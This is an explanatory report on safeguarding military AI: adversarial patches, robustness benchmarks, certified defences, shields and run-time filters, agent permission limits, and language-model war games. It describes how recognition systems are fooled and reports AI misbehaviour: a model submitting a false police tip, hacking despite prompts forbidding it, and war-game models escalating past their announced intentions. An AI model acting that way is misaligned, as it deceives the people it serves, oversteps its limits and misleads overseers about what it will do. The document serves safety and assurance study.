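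A defence against adversarial patches can also lead a targeting system to kill the wrong people. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports tests on photographs of 30 kinds of printed patch, taken at different distances, angles and light levels. Some defences removed the patches, but one of these, which masks suspicious regions, tended to mistake people for patches. A targeting system with that defence could overlook civilians standing next to a vehicle.

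### The Marines and the cardboard box

People can fool a recognition system without using any mathematics. DARPA's Squad X programme developed software to detect people approaching a squad, and its engineers trained the software on Marines who walked around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the sensor without being detected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told the story to the defence analyst Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose retells it in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

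This was one small test of an early system, and Scharre cautioned that it did not reflect what AI could do in 2023. It still illustrates how little an opponent may need to fool such a system. The Marines didn't need a copy of the software or any knowledge of how it worked. They guessed that it had only learned what a walking person looks like, and they found several ways around it in a day. A test in which people kept walking normally would not have revealed this weakness.

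### GARD and the scores under attack

DARPA's main effort against this kind of trickery was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD. DARPA's *GARD* explains that earlier defences usually worked only against particular attacks, and that the programme aimed to develop ones that would stop broad categories of attack. GARD researchers released a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a set of photographs of physical patches. The programme wound down in fiscal 2024, and DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Turek called the resulting defences "state-of-the-art", which compares them with existing defences, but a commander can't tell from that how often they fail.

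Nobody in the Pentagon seems to know that figure. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested attacks in well-controlled settings and have not shown them working in operations, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The risks could be larger or smaller than those tests suggest, since a patch that works on a quiet street may fail in smoke and mud. SABER, the successor to GARD, is building a red team to play the enemy and attack autonomous ground and air vehicles under realistic conditions. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract for the work in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

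Civilian benchmarks usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 defended models published up to 2024. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%, which most people would barely see. On ImageNet, which has larger images and a thousand categories, the defended models averaged 46.69% robust accuracy under an attack half as strong.

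Making a model more robust also tends to make it less accurate on ordinary images. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images right, about six points more than the most robust one. The defended models scored an average of 7.59 points lower than undefended models of the same or a similar design. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns more generally that attempts to make AI more robust tend to solve one problem and worsen another. If the battery's classifier resisted deception but made more mistakes on ordinary airliners, it might increase the number of wrongful engagements.

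Even these scores could be too favourable, because they depend on how hard the testers tried. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a stronger, standard set of attacks, and found that most were less robust than claimed by more than ten percentage points. Another group tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the worst type for each model, as an enemy could, accuracy fell below random guessing.

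### What certified robustness covers

Certified robustness tries to end this contest with a proof. It guarantees that no change smaller than a given size can alter the model's label for a given input. The method that researchers have taken furthest on large images is randomised smoothing. The system makes thousands of copies of the input, adds random noise of strength σ to each, and takes the label the model chooses most often. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the formula for the safe distance:

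*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ is a cautious low estimate of how often the winning label appears, *p*₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01, *r* is about 1.16.

The certificate gives less protection than it seems to. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one colour pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is already outside the certified distance. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by less than one step out of 255 before the certificate stops applying. The certificate therefore covers faint noise across the whole picture, but not a bright sticker, a somersault or a copied transponder code.

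Fewer images can be certified correctly as the distance grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that one method from 2020 could certify correct labels for 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.5 and 29.2% at a distance of 3. These distances add up the changes to all pixels, so they are not comparable with the 1.16 above.

Smoothing is also slow, and its certificates can be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model per image, and that up to about 0.1% of certificates may be false. For the battery, that could mean 100 false certificates in a campaign. *LipNeXt* belongs to a different family of methods, which build the network so that its scores can never change faster than a known rate. If each score can change by at most *K* for every unit of change in the input, and the top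 label leads by a margin *m*, no change smaller than *m*/(2*K*) can overturn it. This guarantee is certain and needs no repeated runs, but it only covers small changes. Wang and colleagues describe certified defences as rare for software that must locate objects in an image as well as label them, and report that one of the few stops working when the patches are large or numerous.

The most important limit for high-regret actions is that a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so the label can still be wrong. If the classifier mistakes an airliner for a bomber, smoothing may certify that no small disturbance would change the label. During a campaign, nobody can tell which certified labels are wrong.

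### Why random tests say little about an enemy

If the classifier fails on one in a million of the ways an aircraft could appear, a test with 100,000 random tracks would find no failure about nine times in ten, and the testers would reasonably report a very low error rate. But an enemy with a copy of the classifier who can try 1,000 variations a second would find a failure in about 17 minutes on average, even by trying them at random. Methods guided by the model's scores are much faster. Once the enemy finds a failure, every attacking aircraft can use it, and the error rate for those aircraft rises from one in a million to nearly 100%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

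An error rate therefore depends on both the classifier and whoever chooses its inputs. This problem is separate from how many trials testers need to show a low error rate, because even a test with a billion random tracks would not measure the error rate on tracks that someone has chosen deliberately.

Keeping the classifier secret gives only limited protection. Wang and colleagues made a digital patch using only the undefended detector, then tested it on versions of that detector with other researchers' defences added. The detectors' average confidence fell from above 0.9 to between 0.31 and 0.48, so an attacker could fool software they had never seen. An enemy who captures one launcher, or trains a similar model on similar data, might be able to do the same.

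The enemy can also attack the abstention rule. A few hundred cheap drones with odd shapes and erratic flight paths would all look unfamiliar, and the battery would correctly pass them all to the operator. The operator must then either let the queue grow, with real attackers in it, or lower the threshold so that the battery decides more cases alone. Lowering it is more dangerous, because the safety of any airliners still in the sky then depends on a classifier that the enemy has been studying all morning.

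## Blocking forbidden actions at the moment of decision

However well engineers train the battery's classifier, the battery will sometimes propose firing on an aircraft it should not fire on. A run-time filter can stop that proposal from reaching the launcher. The filter is a hand-written program, much smaller than the learned system, that checks each proposed action against the hard constraints and either passes it on or replaces it with the safe fallback. Arkin's ethical governor had the same structure.

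In this design, the learned system's output has no effect until the filter accepts it, so nobody has to trust the learned system. The filter is small enough for engineers to check line by line, and they can retrain the learned system every week without rechecking the filter.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Apprenticeship Bootstrapping via Deep Learning with a Safety Net for UAV-UGV Interaction*, built a simple version of such a block. A neural network steered a small drone above three ground robots in a test room. Before each move, software predicted whether the drone would come too close to an obstacle or the edge of the test area, using four coordinate comparisons per obstacle. If so, the drone hovered until the network proposed an acceptable move or a person took over. Looking one move ahead is enough for a slow drone that can stop in mid-air, but not for a missile.

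### Shielding

Shielding extends the check to everything that could follow from an action. It has four steps:

1. Build a model that lists, for every state and every action, all the states that could come next.
2. Mark the forbidden states.
3. Work backwards. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a forbidden state, then every state in which each action could lead to a removed one, and repeat until nothing changes.
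4. In use, admit a proposed action only if every state it could lead to is still on the list. Otherwise take the safe fallback.

In symbols, *W*₀ is the set of states that are not forbidden, and each pass keeps

*W*ₖ₊₁ = {*s* in *W*ₖ : some action keeps every possible next state in *W*ₖ}.

When a pass removes nothing, every remaining state has at least one action that stays inside the set. A system that starts there can therefore stay safe indefinitely, whatever the learned component proposes.

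Take an interceptor that flies for 20 seconds, and an airliner that moves at 250 metres a second. The forbidden state is an explosion at the place where the airliner is. With one second of flight left, the airliner has to be more than 250 metres from the interception point, and with two seconds left, more than 500. Working back to the launch gives

20 × 250 = 5,000 metres.

If the airliner were 3 kilometres away, a launch would break no rule at that moment, but the shield would still block it because nothing the battery did after launch could rule out a collision.

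Suppose the battery can destroy its own missile in flight until two seconds before the interception. The airliner then only has to be more than 500 metres away at that point. The shield could allow the launch with the airliner 3 kilometres away, and order the missile destroyed if the airliner came too close.

A real margin would have to be wider to cover the reach of the warhead, the radar's error and any movement since the last position reading (a kilometre if the reading is four seconds old). The target may also turn, which moves the interception point and could add another 5 kilometres if the target flies as fast as the airliner.

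According to *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the shields that Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed block unsafe actions during both training and use. This lets a system learn without causing the catastrophe, provided that the model in step one is right. But a system that never experiences the consequences of a forbidden action may keep proposing it, so engineers should penalise each blocked proposal in training and count the blocked proposals in use. A rising count is a sign that the learned system is getting worse, which the shield would otherwise hide.

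Shields also have to cover combinations of systems. Two neighbouring batteries might each be allowed to hold fire on an attacker because the other could still stop it, but if both do, the attacker gets through. *Generating Local Shields* describes research into setting separate limits for each agent so that every combination of permitted actions is safe.

### Control barrier functions

Listing every state works for a board game or a coarse grid, but an aircraft's position and speed vary continuously. Engineers write the motion as an equation instead, *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, and require every command to satisfy the control-barrier-function condition:

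∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

- *x* is the state, such as position, heading and speed, and *ẋ* is its rate of change.
- *u* is the command, such as a roll rate.
- *f*(*x*) is how the state would change with no command, and *g*(*x*) is how strongly the command changes it.
- *h*(*x*) is the safety margin, which is zero at the boundary, positive on the safe side and negative beyond it.
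- ∇*h*(*x*) is the gradient, which measures how the margin responds to each part of the state. The whole left side is therefore the speed at which the margin is growing or shrinking.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It sets how fast the margin may shrink.

Suppose *h* is a drone's distance from an air corridor and α(*h*) = 0.1*h*, with distances in metres and time in seconds. The drone may approach at up to 500 metres a second when it is 5,000 metres away and up to 100 metres a second when it is 1,000 metres away, but it may not approach at all at the boundary. A drone that starts outside the corridor and always meets the condition never enters it. The filter usually picks the permitted command closest to the one the learned system proposed, so its corrections can be small.

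Aircraft complicate this because a jet has to roll before it can turn, and it can only turn so tightly. Near the boundary, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get around this with a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. Their software continually simulates what would happen if the jet began the turn now, and uses the smallest margin along that simulated path as *h*. It then mixes the two commands:

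command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = *e*^(−β*h*).

The number β sets how late the mixing begins. If *h* is in seconds and β is 1, the pilot has more than 99% of the control when the margin is five seconds. At one second the fallback has 37%, and at zero it has full control.

A launch order is a yes-or-no action, so mixing doesn't help in deciding whether the battery should fire. Barrier functions are more useful for keeping armed drones out of a corridor.

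### Simplex and run-time assurance

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture to let engineers upgrade control software without endangering the machine it controls. It has an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that hands over to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the machine. Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example, because its flight computers could fall back on control laws based on the older 747's.

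Aviation engineers now use the term run-time assurance for this whole family, including designs that adjust a command instead of switching controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines the safety of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a jet back into formation. In the test, a run-time assurance system keeps the jet inside a boundary and away from the lead aircraft, and a safety pilot is ready to take over.

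Its test plan includes flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network. This is worth copying because a script can propose a particular dangerous command on every flight, when a network might propose it only once in a million. The battery's testers could send the filter thousands of forbidden launch orders without knowing anything about the classifier.

### Ground-collision avoidance, a filter that has saved lives

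The best evidence for run-time filters in military use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on American F-16 fighters in late 2014. Hard turns can make a pilot black out, and the undamaged jet may then fly into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The software predicts the aircraft's path from its navigation data and performance, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. According to Lockheed Martin, it has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Two of those pilots had passed out over Nevada, about six months apart, Popular Science reported. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision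 Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground.

Here the untrusted component is a human, and the filter works without modelling why the pilot is flying toward a mountain. That is encouraging for filtering learned systems, which are just as hard to predict. But preventing ground collisions is unusually well suited to this approach because GPS gives the aircraft's position, the terrain is already mapped, and pulling up is almost always safe.

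### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that an AI agent can fly with safety pilots aboard. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, after teaching themselves to dogfight in billions of simulated runs. The simulator had no rule against overloading the airframe, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that engineers added structural limits before the live flights. DARPA (2023) found no major problems in the first flights but did find some differences from the simulations.

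The U.S. Air Force says the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the jet fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to take control in the flights before the dogfights. According to a DARPA video quoted by Breaking Defense (2024), the jet never violated human norms for safe flight.

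However, the two jets exchanged data throughout the dogfights, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*, so the agent did not have to locate or identify its opponent.

Singletary and colleagues tested their filter on the same aircraft in September 2024, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter passed all 14 tests. In one, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700, and the filter prevented both. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick, and the filter kept its commands between 0.2 and 4 g, but the jet overshot by a fraction of a g because it responded with a slight delay. The overshoot was harmless to a pilot, but the filter's simplified equations had ruled it out, so a proof based on such equations doesn't guarantee that the real aircraft will stay exactly within its limits.

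Those flights did not combine the filter with a learned pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, a 2024 paper, combined the two in simulation, where a neural network flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft.

In April 2026 the Air Force tested "enhanced safety rules" on the real jet, meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Kohler's announcement, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades, aligns human researchers*, does not report how often the rules intervened. In a parallel programme, an agent used the jet's own infrared sensor to find a T-38 trainer, instead of relying on shared position data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The testers had supplied the T-38, though, so the agent could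 succeed without being able to tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one.

### Whether the guarantee holds for the battery

A filter's guarantee depends on knowing the state and having the right model of motion and a safe fallback. All three are harder in air defence than in ground-collision avoidance.

The state is usually an estimate. Nguyen and colleagues' drone avoided this problem because it flew in a room about 6.6 by 5 metres, where motion-capture cameras reported its position 100 times a second. Gao, Gautam and colleagues explain in *Physical AI* (2026) that a robot outside a laboratory gets partial measurements with different errors and delays. A shield can allow for this by tracking every state the system might be in. The shield in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) restricts the agent to actions that are safe in all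 of them.

That works well for position. If the radar could be wrong by 200 metres, the filter widens the margin by 200 metres. But a filter that has to allow for every possible identity can permit a launch only when the battery has ruled out that the track is an airliner. The battery can never rule that out for most tracks, so the filter would block nearly every launch.

Designers can compromise by letting the filter permit a launch when the probability that the track is hostile exceeds 0.999. Probabilistic shields make this compromise rigorous by limiting the chance of a violation. For the battery, though, that probability would come from the classifier, so the filter would be rechecking the same doubtful evidence instead of imposing a hard constraint. If the classifier mistakes a damaged airliner for a bomber and the filter relies on the same track file, the filter will approve the launch.

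Ground-collision avoidance doesn't have this difficulty, because surveyors mapped the terrain before the flight and nobody is disguising it. Similarly, the conditions that best protect airliners from the battery are those fixed in advance, such as a corridor on a map or a range limit.

The model of motion is a smaller problem but still needs care. Singletary and colleagues treat the jet as a single point and ignore the wind. An airliner with a strong tailwind can cover 300 metres a second over the ground, so the 5-kilometre margin would have to be 6 kilometres. Engineers can handle errors like this by assuming the worst plausible speed, because an airliner's speed can't triple, but they have no comparable limit on how an enemy might behave.

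An aircraft can fall back on pulling up and a drone on hovering, but an air-defense battery that falls back on holding fire may let a missile hit the city it defends. Suppose engineers forbid both shooting down an airliner and letting a missile reach the city. When a cruise missile flies close behind an airliner, firing may destroy the airliner and holding fire may let the missile through, so the backward calculation removes that state from the safe set. It then removes every state that could lead there, which might include ordinary airliner traffic overhead. The safe set can end up empty, in which case the shield has no action it can permit. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which constraint gives way, and the shield can then enforce only the other one absolutely.

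### Two checks that fail together

If a learned system wrongly proposes to fire on one innocent aircraft in 1,000, and a filter misses one wrongful proposal in 100, a designer might multiply:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

Over the battery's campaign, that would mean about one wrongful engagement instead of 100. But as with the battery's written conditions, a single cause can make both checks fail, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. The table uses the failure rates above and varies the share of the learned system's errors whose cause also makes the filter fail.

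| Share of errors with a shared cause | Both fail, about once in | Wrongful engagements per 100,000 tracks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 2 |
| 10% | 9,200 | 11 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 50 |

When one error in ten has a shared cause, the filter reduces wrongful engagements by a factor of nine instead of 100. Improving the filter then hardly helps, because even if it never failed for any other reason, ten of the 11 wrongful engagements would remain.

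In December 2023, an F-16 crashed off South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather. The pilot lost the primary flight and navigation instruments together, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. The backup failed too, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* reports, and the pilot ejected. Auto GCAS also relies on GPS, according to AFRL, so a similar fault could disable a collision filter just when a disoriented pilot needs it.

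Writing the two programs separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently either. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of these, far more than would be expected if the failures were independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

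The best remedy is to give the filter different evidence. A live feed from civil air traffic control could show that an airliner is overhead even if bad data from the battery's radar has caused the classifier to misidentify it. Engineers should also give the filter its own power supply and clock. They can then look for shared causes of failure by breaking one input at a time, such as the transponder receiver, and counting how often the proposal and the check are both wrong.

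### The cost of blocking too much

A filter can also stop launches that should go ahead. Suppose ten airliners are inside the circle that the battery defends, which has a radius of 20 kilometres. If their 5-kilometre margins don't overlap, they close 62% of the area to fire. If the battery can destroy its missile until the last two seconds, the margins can be smaller and close only 0.6%. Paying for a dependable abort mechanism may therefore protect the city more than improving the classifier would, without making the airliners less safe.

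Unnecessary interventions also make people stop using a filter. Suppose the filter blocks launches at 99 of the 100 innocent aircraft that the classifier flags, and at ten of the 198 attackers. Although this filter performs very well, the crew will remember the ten attackers it kept them from firing at. If they switch it off during a raid, the 99 innocent aircraft lose their protection. An override should therefore apply to one track at a time and expire quickly.

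Aviation engineers treat needless alarms as a safety problem. Auto GCAS waits until the last instant partly because pulling up earlier would interrupt legitimate low flying. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) says that ACAS X, which warns airliners of mid-air collisions, was designed to give fewer unnecessary alerts than the existing system as well as to reduce collisions. On nearly six million encounters generated by a computer model, ACAS X cut the chance of a near-collision by about a fifth, from 2.2 to 1.7 in 10,000. Moving an alert threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better prediction made it possible to reduce both.

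### Permission limits for software agents

If the battery is a language-model agent, its actions are requests to other software, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an order. The filter is then a permission system. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the governing rule, least privilege, in 1975: every program should have only the access it needs for its job. For the battery's agent, that might mean:

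- It can read tracks and flight plans but not change them.
- It can draft an engagement order but does not hold the cryptographic key that signs it, and the launcher rejects unsigned orders.
- Its permissions expire at the end of each watch, or when the mission changes.
- It cannot edit the filter, the filter's maps or the log of its own actions.

These limits are much stronger than an instruction not to fire. An agent without the signing key can't launch a missile, however badly it misunderstands its orders and whatever text an enemy has slipped into its data. The filter also gets exact information about the relevant state, because the operating system records which program is trying to open which file. In this respect, permissions are more like mapped terrain than target identity.

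Permission systems are weaker against harm that arises indirectly. Suppose engineers let the agent correct errors in the flight-plan database, which seems harmless. If the agent deletes an airliner's plan as a duplicate, the airliner loses the protection of the transponder condition, even though the agent never requested a launch. The agent could also cause harm by sending a neighbouring battery a message that wrongly calls a track hostile. A permission system can check whether the agent is allowed to send messages, but not whether a message is true.

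Engineers therefore have to treat everything the filter reads as part of the filter. This is manageable for one battery with four databases, but much harder when an agent can write programs and call other agents.

### CLARA

DARPA's CLARA programme (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) is a challenge to the practice of adding a filter afterwards. It aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which derives conclusions from written rules and can show each step. DARPA's *CLARA* describes the industry's usual method as tacking reasoning components onto a language model or other learned system, and describes the resulting assurance as weak. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, gives the example of a network that links sensors to weapons, where the rule against targeting anything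 too close to a school bus should be inside the models.

DeepProbLog, an existing tool that Grosof cites, shows how this could work. A neural network turns an image into probabilities, logical rules combine them into a conclusion, and errors in the conclusion help train both parts. A targeting system built this way could learn to recognise school buses partly from its mistakes about whether an attack was permissible. The rules would stay readable, so a lawyer could check them and an engineer could change a single line.

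The projects are small. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports a maximum of $2 million each for a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. DARPA (2026) planned to start on 22 June 2026, so the first phase should end around September 2027. By then, each system has to produce automatic proofs of its answers, make no more errors than the best existing methods, and have a running time that doesn't increase sharply as the problem grows.

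These are useful goals, but a proof only shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. If the neural network misses the bus, the system can prove that no bus is nearby and that the attack is allowed. The planned measure of reliability, the area under the ROC curve or something similar, is also a poor fit for high-regret actions. That area is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The battery's classifier would get about 0.995 out of 1, even though about a third of the aircraft it flags are innocent.

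CLARA's proposed way of keeping the computation manageable creates another difficulty. Describing every possible combination of 600 true-or-false statements takes 2^600 probabilities, more than any computer could store. Grosof suggests splitting the statements into 60 groups of ten and treating the groups as independent, which takes only about 61,000. But if the battery's engineers put "the transponder has failed" and "the aircraft has left its corridor" in different groups, the system would treat an airliner with an electrical fault as almost impossible, and would have a valid proof of that conclusion.

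## Language models that advise on or direct the use of force

If a language-model agent controls an air-defense battery, its owners can give it a prohibition in plain English, such as "Never recommend or order an attack on a civilian aircraft," without first translating it into conditions on radar data. The model may apply the order to cases that no engineer listed, such as an airliner whose crew radios that the plane has lost electrical power. But a written order only makes the forbidden output less likely, and the remaining probability is usually far too high for a high-regret action.

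### Why a written prohibition only changes the odds

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

No finite score produces a probability of zero. Suppose the battery's agent has to answer with one word about a civilian aircraft, and the scores are 8 for "hold", 6 for "refer" and 0 for "engage". The probability of "engage" is then about 0.0003, or about 30 expected wrongful engagements in 100,000 tracks. If further training lowers that score to −5, the expected number falls to 0.2. But the scores depend on the model's entire input. If a report of an incoming raid raises the score for "engage" from −5 to 5, its probability rises to about 4%.

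Engineers can make the model always choose the highest-scoring word, which would be "hold" in all three cases. This removes the randomness, but "engage" could still score highest in a different context, and the agent would then give the wrong answer every time that context occurred.

An output is excluded only if software removes it from the model's options. If the battery accepts only "hold" and "refer" from the model, the model can't order a launch. This permission limit works well for fixed commands but badly for free text. An agent can write "track 4071 matches the missile reported at 06:10" without using a forbidden word, and an officer may fire because of that sentence.

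For free text, developers and users rely on four methods: written principles, refusal training, instructions in the prompt and separate classifiers.

In 2022, Anthropic described a way to train a model on written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle such as "choose the less harmful response", and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 calls a few of its prohibitions "hard constraints". These instructions are absolute, but the model learns them through training, so they don't work like software that checks a transponder code before every launch.

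In refusal training, people or other models rate answers, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rated ones more common. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, because otherwise it may learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well. The best policy under this arrangement has a known form:

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

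Here π₀ is the original model, *r* is the reward for answer *y* to request *x*, and β sets how strongly developers penalise drift from it. If a forbidden answer earns 10 points less than a refusal and β is 1, training cuts its odds relative to the refusal by a factor of about 22,000. But the penalty is finite, like those for the battery's wrongful engagements, and it applies reliably only to requests similar to those the raters saw.

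Refusal rates change from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When it worked as an agent without the extra safeguards used in products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so the developers had probably shifted the balance between refusing legitimate requests and helping with malicious ones. A military customer would have to retest every prohibition after each update, including those the supplier hadn't meant to change.

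Users can also put a prohibition in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking an automated test in which it had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a false tip implying that it had seen somebody near the scene. The prompt banned logins, new accounts, personal details, purchases and destructive submissions, but it did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, so little harm followed.

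That prompt had the same weakness as the battery's four written conditions. It listed only the harms its writers could think of, and the model did something else, although one might have expected a language model to see that a false murder tip was against the spirit of the list. A broader instruction might have prevented it, but even an instruction against the exact behaviour sometimes fails. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, gives a 3.8% "hacking" rate for Claude Mythos Preview in computer-use tests where the prompts prohibited hacking.

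A separate classifier can act as a run-time filter for language, reading the request, the answer or both and blocking what it judges to be forbidden. This lets a company sell one model with different limits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everybody, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Because a classifier is itself a learned system, it sometimes blocks permitted text and sometimes lets forbidden text through. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce their false alarms. During an air raid, a false alarm from such a classifier could block a legitimate order to fire.

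People can also bypass all four kinds of limit deliberately.

### Language models in war games

Researchers can't start a real crisis to test a model's restraint, so they use war games. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each game, copies of one language model led eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. They could choose among 27 actions, from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, though nuclear strikes were rare. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been through safety training, which suggests that the training helps.

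Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more detailed test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as descriptions without numbers. Twelve of the games had a deadline. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one.

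At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached or passed three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

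None of the models ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's results matter most for anyone writing a prohibition. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games. Someone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it too cautious. The results with a deadline are relevant to air defence, where there is always a short deadline. Payne's explanation for the change is that safety training "appears to set thresholds, not absolute limits". One would expect this if training lowers an action's score and the context can raise it again.

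The two all-out wars in GPT-5.2's row were accidents. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the software then raised both to the maximum. So GPT-5.2 kept its own limit, but that limit was so close to all-out war that one random error was enough to cause it. Engineers who build shields add a margin to allow for such errors, but the model's training doesn't seem to have given it one.

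The models' announcements were also a poor guide to what they would do. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at high levels it went further than it had announced 60% of the time. A model's answer when asked whether it would ever attack civilians is therefore weak evidence of whether it will. These results don't show that Claude would deceive its own commander, because the models were allowed to bluff.

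### What a war game can show

Payne's games provide a counterexample to the claim that language models always show nuclear restraint, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove it. They also identify time pressure as a condition that testers of other systems should include. The games don't establish how likely a deployed system is to recommend a nuclear strike.

There were few games, so if 20 out of 21 involve nuclear use, the true rate for that set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the stories, rather than the time limits, may explain some of the difference. Some prompts also strongly encouraged escalation. One told the rising power that its opportunity might never come again, and the models repeated the phrase when explaining why they had escalated. No human players took part, so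 the games can't show whether officers given the same fictional briefings would have done better.

Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis scenario to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed it.

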